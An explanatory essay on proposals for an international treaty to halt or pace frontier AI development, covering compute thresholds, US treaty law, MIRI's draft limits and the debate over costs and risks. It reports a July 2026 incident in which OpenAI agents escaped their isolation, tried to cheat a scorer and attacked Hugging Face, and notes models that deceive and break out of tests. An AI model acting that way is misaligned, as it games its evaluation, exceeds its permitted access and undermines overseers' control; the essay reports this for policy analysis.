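# A treaty to halt or slow frontier AI development: limits, verification, enforcement and the role of company leaders

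## What is being proposed, and why the idea returned in 2026

Under the proposed treaty, states would agree to stop or slow the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers and campaigners have drafted versions since 2023. Supporters fear that competing companies will build systems that nobody can reliably control, and they want governments to act together because a company or country that stops alone may lose its place to a rival. Opponents doubt that states could check one another's compliance, or think that delay would do more harm than good. The idea gained momentum in 2026 because AI systems had taken over a growing share of AI research, and because in July a large group of AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems during a test.

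### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability so far. Building one takes chips (specialised processors, which companies link by the tens of thousands in data centres), data (mostly text, code and images) and methods (the model's design and the algorithms that train it). In the long first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Repeating this over trillions of pieces of text produces a system that has broad knowledge but is not yet directed at particular tasks. Developers then refine it, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program and a scorer rewards successful attempts. They also use this later stage to teach the model rules of conduct.

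In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes AI models as "grown more than designed" and regards large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them. Developers cannot identify a model's dangers from its design, and they learn much of what it can do only after training it. This is one reason proposals for a limit tend to concentrate on training and not only on sale or use.

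Compute is the computation that trains or runs a model and, by extension, the chips that supply it. Engineers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The total for a run is the number of chips times the speed of each times the duration. An Nvidia H100, a common yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If a company gets 40% of that in practice, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. A run of that size needs buildings, electricity and many purchases.

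*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for an international agreement and found that most rely on a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which rules apply. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Because few firms make the chips, compute is also "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase the paper quotes from earlier research. The other inputs are much harder to count. There is no standard measure for the amount and quality of training data, and people can share a new training method in a file or remember it.

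Compute is still only a proxy for danger. Scaling laws are observed patterns and could fail. Algorithmic progress produces more capable models from the same compute, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models over time. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers also disagree about whether to count only pretraining or to include later refinement and running the finished model. Policymakers have used compute thresholds anyway, to trigger oversight rather than prohibitions. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

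### Halting, pacing, banning and promising

Public debate often runs together four different things.

A halt, or moratorium, stops frontier development for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions. It need not affect models already in use or AI research in general. Pacing means slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explicitly rules out a halt to training. Companies would continue, but would take the time to align their models (make them behave as people intend) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. A halt is easier to define than pacing because an inspector only has to check whether anyone has trained a model above the agreed limit, whereas parties to a pacing agreement must first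 settle what counts as speed and how fast is too fast.

A ban on specified dangerous systems allows everything short of those systems. The usual candidate is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such a ban restricts the industry less today than a halt does. But if developers discover a model's abilities only after training, they may build a banned system before anyone knows it, so the ban also needs a limit on something inspectors can observe earlier.

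Voluntary commitments bind only the company that makes them, and the company decides when they apply. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI committed to slowing or stopping work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. It had just done this after the July incident, when it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Such steps fall far short of a halt, as the same document shows. In August OpenAI moved its new Astra model into more secure research environments, and Astra's share of the chips fell sharply the following week, but researchers increased other models' share enough to offset about 85% of the drop. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, a promise that has no effect until someone builds a way to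 verify what they are doing.

### What makes a limit binding

After negotiators agree on a text, governments sign it, but most modern treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them, by formally consenting and exchanging or depositing a document to prove it. Years can pass between signature and ratification. The European Union signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in September 2024 and ratified it in May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and the database lists no ratification by either.

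The U.S. Constitution lets the President make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur", in the clause quoted at the top of the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*. With all 100 senators present, that means 67 votes, so 34 opponents can block a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that senators vote on a resolution of ratification, and its passage lets the President ratify the treaty. Senators may also attach conditions, which the President must accept in order to ratify, and any change they make to the text needs the consent of the other parties. For instance, senators wary of China could demand that the President first certify that inspectors have the access they need.

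Even a ratified treaty may not bind companies, because it puts obligations on states. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) explains that many treaty provisions are not "self-executing", meaning that American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A cap on training runs would almost certainly need such a law, with an agency to apply it and penalties for firms that ignored it. Congress could also override the treaty domestically with a later statute. The United States would then be in breach of its obligation to the other parties, according to *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law.

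Presidents usually make international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. By the estimates that Mulligan cites, more than 90% of American international agreements are executive agreements, which still bind the country under international law. Congress authorizes some of these through ordinary legislation in both houses, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement. Others rest on the President's own constitutional powers, and it is unclear whether courts would give effect to one that Congress opposed. No court has settled which subjects require a treaty. The legal scholar John Yoo has argued that arms control does, while other scholars hold that an agreement approved by both houses is a complete substitute. A President who wanted to join an AI halt without the support of 67 senators could therefore plausibly use an executive agreement, but would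 probably face a lawsuit.

A political declaration, or non-binding instrument, creates no legal obligations and changes no law, so a state can drop it without breaching a legal duty. Governments can conclude one in days, and it may still carry moral and political weight.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2025 statement

The call for a pause first reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.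 Developers and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would oversee. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, but Silicon Valley did not heed it, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted.

Amodei still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023. He argues that models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is persuasive about laboratory research, but it does not address the other half of the letter, which asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute and a system of audits. Governments could have begun that work in 2023 because it did not depend on having more capable models to study.

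On 22 October 2025 the institute tried again with a much shorter text, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the total has since passed 134,000. The early signatories came from camps that rarely sign anything together. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

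Unlike the 2023 letter, which had a date and a yardstick, the 2025 statement sets conditions and names nobody to judge when they have been met. It also sets a fairly low bar for superintelligence. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", and "most" is a good deal less than "nearly all". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. The practical difference is small, since nobody could lawfully build superintelligence until those measures existed.

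In a poll of Americans that the institute released the same day, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the 5% figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because someone can want regulation and still want the race.

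### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's post of June 2026 concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. In the full form, an AI system would design and build its successor without human help. Anthropic has not reached that point and does not regard it as inevitable, but by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running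 time, at a cost of about $18,000. However, humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

OpenAI reported a similar shift in September. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been less than the human staff's. Running time is a crude measure of research, and people still set the direction. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic's evidence on judgement is also mixed. In cases the company picked because the human researcher had made a mistake, its best model proposed a better next step 64% of the time. When the human's choice was already strong, the model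 did so about 20% of the time.

Even partial automation of AI research matters to the case for a limit. When people do the research, their number and working hours limit its speed. As AI systems take over, the supply of compute matters more and human checking becomes the bottleneck, as code review already has at Anthropic. Anthropic also warns that if a model with a rare tendency to misbehave helps build the next one, the tendency could become more frequent and less understood with each generation, until people lose control. The company presents this as one possible future, alongside one in which well-aligned models solve the problem themselves. Pachocki, who strongly expects that the present pace could continue until AI systems improve themselves, wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

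The second development was an actual failure. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools, to work on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they began to look for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. Some risked their own scores in experiments to gather information for the rest.

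METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they used AI tools they call "often unreliable" for much of the reading. OpenAI set the range of dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information. METR acknowledges that its drafting was affected by its wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its conclusions. The technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no legal duty to reveal so much.

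The damage was minimal and nobody was hurt, but one of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the episode "a major warning shot". It could be read as an argument for stronger isolation and for test questions that have answers, and OpenAI did tighten its research environments afterwards. Amodei draws a wider lesson because milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. The July events do not establish that forecast, but they do show that agents from a leading laboratory can pursue a score together, for days, across boundaries that their developer had set. This happened in an internal test, so a law covering only released products would not have applied.

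By the end of that month, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development, as ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported. The United States and China have since opened a dialogue on AI. As of December 2026, no binding international limit on frontier AI development exists. The only binding treaty devoted to AI is still the Council of Europe's convention, which had 21 signatories by June, according to the Council of Europe (2026). It covers whether the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit compute or capability.

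## What a halt would gain and what it would cost

The fullest case for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty and defend it roughly as follows. Developers are making AI systems more capable faster than they are learning to understand and control them. A mistake with a sufficiently capable system could be permanent. No developer can remove the danger by stopping alone, because the others would carry on. Governments should therefore stop all of them together, and should do it early, because nobody knows exactly how capable a system must be to become dangerous.

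### How strong the premises are

Nobody can directly set a trained model's goals. Researchers can link some of its internal numbers to particular inputs or outputs, but they cannot say with confidence how it will act in unfamiliar situations. Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers have not solved: users still find prompts that make models break their rules, and models still lie and exploit flaws in tests instead of doing the task. The premise requires only that capability advance faster than safety research, which becomes more likely as AI systems take over research while people still do the checking.

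People usually make a technology safe by learning from its accidents. MIRI accepts that humanity could probably survive a cyberattack, a war or mass unemployment brought on by AI. But if an AI system became capable enough to disempower humanity permanently, there would be no second attempt, and the hardest alignment problems may appear only at that level. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. These estimates are expert judgements, not measurements.

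The claim of irreversibility is weakest on timing. People noticed and survived the July failure, and if failures worsen gradually, there will be more warnings before a fatal one. MIRI replies that a warning does not show how close a fatal failure is. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog. Stopping early is also more practical, because once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, inspectors must control every computer that could run it, which is much more intrusive than controlling training.

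Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI restraint, a leader who pauses alone can hold out for about 12 months, mostly because the model assumes that catching up takes 12 months. Both periods are short. Scher also notes that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. A government that fully believed this would have no reason to race. The race continues because governments and companies doubt the danger or expect to control what they build, so a treaty depends on changing their minds as well as on solving a coordination problem.

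### What people would do with the time

Amodei used to ask advocates of a pause what they would do with the extra time. He now thinks it could be spent studying current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and he wants to gain that time by pacing development. The important difference under a halt is that researchers would be working with models that were no longer improving.

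Much safety work can be done with current models. They already cheat, deceive and break out of test environments, so researchers can study how training produces this behaviour and try to remove it. Researchers can also improve the tools for inspecting a model's internal numbers and for reading the records of thousands of agents. Companies can protect their models from theft, and governments can train auditors. AI systems can do some of the research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they worked on ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. The paper warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and it did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training.

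Other questions need stronger models. Researchers cannot fully test on a weak model whether a safety method will hold when the model is more capable than the people supervising it, or whether a model that behaves well now would still behave well if it had a real chance of seizing power. Results can fail to transfer even between existing models, as happened when Anthropic tried its agents' supervision method on full-sized models.

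In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) bases a policy on this difference. Safety researchers can study only precursors until developers can build the system they are trying to make safe. Once they have that system, they can test it in confinement and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects this "safety windfall" to bring very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, followed by diminishing returns. On many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which is nearly the opposite of MIRI's advice.

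A late pause relies on developers being able to hold a dangerous system safely while they study it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, doubts that they can. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he argued that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed its release, there would be a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. The company might then feel unable to slow down even if it saw its models going wrong. Christiano therefore wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress now, until they can secure their models and research secrets. The July attack gives his doubt some support. A late pause would be much safer if developers had first shown that they could contain the systems they already have.

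*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a mathematical model to analyse when to pause. Safety knowledge gained early protects more of the later development, but it may lose value as AI systems change. In the model, waiting to pause is better only if stronger AI systems make safety research more productive and the earlier knowledge would have lost value. Both conditions could plausibly hold for some alignment methods, but they are much less plausible for secure data centres and competent regulators, which would still be useful after AI systems changed.

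Researchers disagree about how much time would be enough. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI systems helping (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). MIRI says a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short. It calls relying on AI systems to solve alignment "an irresponsible gamble", because early ones may be too weak to do it and stronger ones too dangerous to trust. Christiano does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, but hopes AI systems will find a solution during the period of fastest progress.

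The time gained also depends on which activities stop. Lifland's group estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Stopping the largest training runs would therefore add little time for safety work if the company's researchers and their AI agents kept improving its methods.

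### The cost of delayed medicine

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a halt would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Bostrom makes this objection in the most detail. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares the world to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation.

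His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine reduces everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching then increases life expectancy if

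(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if *x* is below about 97%.

The limit is this high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. The limit also depends on how much people care about the distant future. In his middle case, Bostrom values each year of life 3% less than the year before. Applying that rate to the original example lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%.

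Launching later is also an option, and Bostrom's next model calculates how long to wait while safety improves. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds in the model to a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Waiting another year makes sense as long as the fall in AI risk over that year is worth more than those deaths. Suppose launching today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting a little over nine years maximises life expectancy, and the risk by then is about 19%. If safety work halves the risk each year, the best wait is just under four years. If it removes only a hundredth, the risk falls too slowly to justify waiting, and launching at once is best. Across a wide range of cases, Bostrom finds that the best wait is longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate.

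The model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is less than 1% of the world's population, whereas the model implies 2.5%. Its figure is too high because it assumes a constant yearly risk of death, when most deaths come in old age. With the lower figure, the best delay would often be longer. Bostrom also assumes that a successful launch brings the medical benefits immediately, although he notes elsewhere that new treatments must go through long clinical trials.

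A halt need not stop medical AI. MIRI's draft treaty would allow current models to stay in use and would exempt safe systems built for particular purposes. The loss would therefore be the additional benefit of more general models, which could be very large but which nobody can estimate well. MIRI admits that its treaty would give up beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

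Some opponents fear that a temporary halt would become permanent. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that heavy investment drives today's progress, that a pause would break its momentum, and that investors would be slow to return. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of never restarting is low. She compares the worry to a burning person refusing to let anyone put out the fire in case they can never get warm again. Her reply is convincing for a halt of a few years, since companies would still have the chips, the knowledge and a strong commercial reason to resume. It is less convincing for the decades that MIRI contemplates, because laws and institutions built to prevent research can outlast the reasons for them.

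### Less careful developers and intrusive governments

Amodei's first reason not to stop is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", adding that AI has great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely. The objection about authoritarian states is very strong against a long halt by one country. It is much weaker against a treaty that includes China, as MIRI proposes, although a state could still cheat or stay out. MIRI concedes that its treaty would give up America's technological lead.

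Lifland's group suggests that the United States start with a short pause to signal that it is serious, then try hard to negotiate with China. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This would limit the harm from a failed attempt, but American leaders would need to know fairly accurately how far ahead they were and restart in time. Racing could also endanger the American lead because, according to Christiano, China could steal the most advanced models from laboratories that put speed before security.

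Checking compliance with a treaty would also give governments new powers. When the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause at a conference in November 2026, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). MIRI accepts that governments could misuse a system that concentrates chips in monitored facilities and tracks researchers. But it argues that the present course is worse, because if a company did manage to build a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. It also notes that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

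Hodak's warning seems exaggerated for the first years of a halt, when frontier training still needs thousands of specialised chips in large buildings, but it becomes more realistic over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate it would fall by a factor of about 240 in five years, and inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues would prohibit the research that causes the fall, because they consider it morally undesirable to end up monitoring home computers. Governments would then have to monitor thousands or tens of thousands of researchers instead. A long halt would therefore restrict liberty whichever way governments enforced it.

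### Whether the danger is overstated

People who use AI at work often doubt the forecasts because they find it less impressive than the forecasts suggest. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, partly agrees. He thinks current models' lack of basic learning abilities limits their productivity in real jobs. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI research itself will speed up.

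Researchers disagree about how urgent a halt is. In November 2026, Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* brought together Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They mainly disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion is, in which AI goes through many rounds of improving itself without needing more chips. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, thinks it is too early to pause.

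The risk of catastrophe depends on both the chance of an explosion and the chance that it ends in disaster. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how future AI systems would treat people and how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice. If one explosion in five ended in disaster, Erdil's figures would imply a 2–4% risk over the three years and Kokotajlo's more than 10%. Even the lower figure would be alarming in any other industry. They agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, that the world needs a plan that makes sense, and that if safety will require a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China.

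Christiano's estimates are closer to Kokotajlo's. He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the present course, and a risk of AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies go ahead as fast as possible, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

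Amodei accepts that the danger is serious but rejects the idea that disaster has a fixed probability. He thinks careful training, inspection and restraint can make the risk very small. His objection is reasonable, but it does not show that developers will take enough care while they compete.

### Facts and values

Many of these disagreements are about facts nobody has established. The most important is how much a year of safety work would reduce the risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes, in order to run its model, that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, but it does not derive this reduction from evidence. If the assumption were true, the benefit of a year's pause would far outweigh the 2.5% chance of dying that Bostrom's model attaches to it. If a year reduced the risk by only one percentage point, going ahead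 would usually be the better choice under Bostrom's model. Experiments on existing models can reduce this uncertainty, as can better evidence on how fast AI research is accelerating and how far the followers are behind the leaders.

More evidence would not settle the disagreements about values. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive now. When he posted it online, he cautioned that it leaves out other important factors, including the effect on existential risk when future generations also count. His earlier work concluded that if they do count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

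People alive now also have conflicting interests. On Bostrom's account, people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, and giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay further. Not everyone who is older agrees. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, partly because he thinks the danger is near. But interests would still conflict even if everyone agreed that a ten-year halt would lower the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. Many patients who are dying now would lose their only chance of a cure, while people not yet born would be more likely to exist.

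## What an agreement would forbid

MIRI's draft treaty bans superintelligence, which it defines as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues set the working limits on things inspectors can count in advance, mainly computation and chips, because governments could not enforce the ban by waiting to see whether a finished system fits the definition. If someone trains a model beyond those limits without permission, the parties are to presume that the aim was superintelligence, so they don't have to prove what the developer intended.

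### The limits in MIRI's draft

The central limit is a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission, and smaller runs do not. To get permission, the developer must report the run beforehand and give staff of the treaty's technical body supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. They check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list, which stops a permitted run from being used to test a new technique. The technical body can also ask for copies of the model during training and suspend the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

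The approval rule would apply well beyond the big companies. Sixteen H100s can exceed 10^22 FLOP in one to three weeks, so a university group in Brazil or India might need approval from both the US and Chinese governments for a fairly ordinary project.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, the refinement that follows pretraining, and any further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from running a model they have already downloaded, but they can try to stop anyone from substantially improving it. The draft limits each run but gives no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a developer could in principle carry out many runs just below 10^22 FLOP, none of which would need approval.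 Negotiators could close this gap by counting all the computation used to train a model.

The limit on chips uses the H100-equivalent, a unit of capacity equal to one Nvidia H100. Any group of connected or co-located AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of total memory, would have to be in a registered facility where inspectors monitor its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them.

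Scher and colleagues call these numbers their best guesses. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they do not expect models trained with less, using the methods of 2025, to be dangerous, and because it leaves some margin for those methods to improve. The limit is slightly below the computation used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. New general-purpose models would therefore start out weaker than many that people already use. Arms control has precedents for a cap below the current maximum. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

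The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, but either the United States or China could veto an exemption. Much of the medical benefit that opponents of a halt fear losing would depend on how readily the body granted exemptions.

### How quickly chips reach the limits

In practice an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its maximum. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would take about five years on 16 H100s and about seven hours on 100,000.

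| Number of H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (post-training limit) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (ban on training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Someone who kept to 16 chips to avoid registration would need years to break the main ban. Scher and colleagues estimate two years instead of five because they assume the cheater uses faster, less precise arithmetic and gets half of the chips' maximum speed.

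The post-training limit is easier to evade. On the same assumptions, 16 unregistered H100s would pass 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. They would lack the memory to refine the largest models easily but could refine many smaller ones. MIRI accepts that the registration limit might have to fall, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents.

A company with a large data centre could switch 100,000 chips from answering users' questions to training a new model and cross the 10^24 threshold within a working day. Inspectors would have to monitor such a site continuously, because even weekly visits could miss an entire violation.

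### Introducing the limits in stages

MIRI proposes registering the largest clusters first because they could be used to break the ban fastest and are the easiest to find. Governments would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the remaining clusters, down to 16 H100-equivalents, would take up to two years. Most AI chips are in a small number of very large facilities, so the early steps would cover most of the world's capacity.

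This timetable, from an appendix by Scher and colleagues, conflicts with the treaty text, which gives the parties 120 days to find and register every cluster of more than 16 chips. The appendix's slower schedule seems more realistic, since MIRI itself expects clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

The same paper outlines a political path to the treaty as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other before large training runs. After that, they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them. The treaty would take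 effect only after these steps, and governments would use the time to work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.

The early steps would be worth taking even if the treaty never followed, because governments need an inventory of chips to enforce almost any rule on frontier training. But these steps would not slow development. If AI research is accelerating as fast as MIRI fears, developers could build the systems the treaty is meant to prevent while the two governments were still exchanging reports.

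### How better methods erode a fixed limit

If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, then after *t* years a run at the cap produces a model that would have required

10^24 × 3^*t* FLOP

with the methods available at the start. After two years, the largest permitted run is equivalent to one nine times larger today. A little later it matches a present-day run of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU AI Act's extra duties begin, and after just over four years it matches one of 10^26.

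To hold capability steady, the technical body would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. It would also have to lower the size limit for unregistered clusters in proportion, from 16 H100s to fewer than two. Six months later, that limit would be a single H100.

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated it from past progress. People did nearly all the research in those years, but AI agents now do much of it at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the current rate could well be higher. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the cap would loosen by a factor of 100 in two years. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of average progress. A regulator who lowered the cap at a steady rate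 would react too late to a jump of that size.

Frequent revision helps with the gradual loosening. At the threefold rate, a cap that governments revise once a year loosens by a factor of three between revisions. If they revised it every two months, it would loosen by only about 20%. Heim and Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend revisions as often as every couple of months.

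Under MIRI's current draft, the head of the technical body can lower the cap immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let a majority of a 15-member council confirm the change. MIRI defends the stricter rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits. But when better methods are already making a cap less restrictive, a government that wants a weaker limit can get one by vetoing a lower cap. The vetoes may still be necessary, because neither country is likely to let others decide how much AI it may train.

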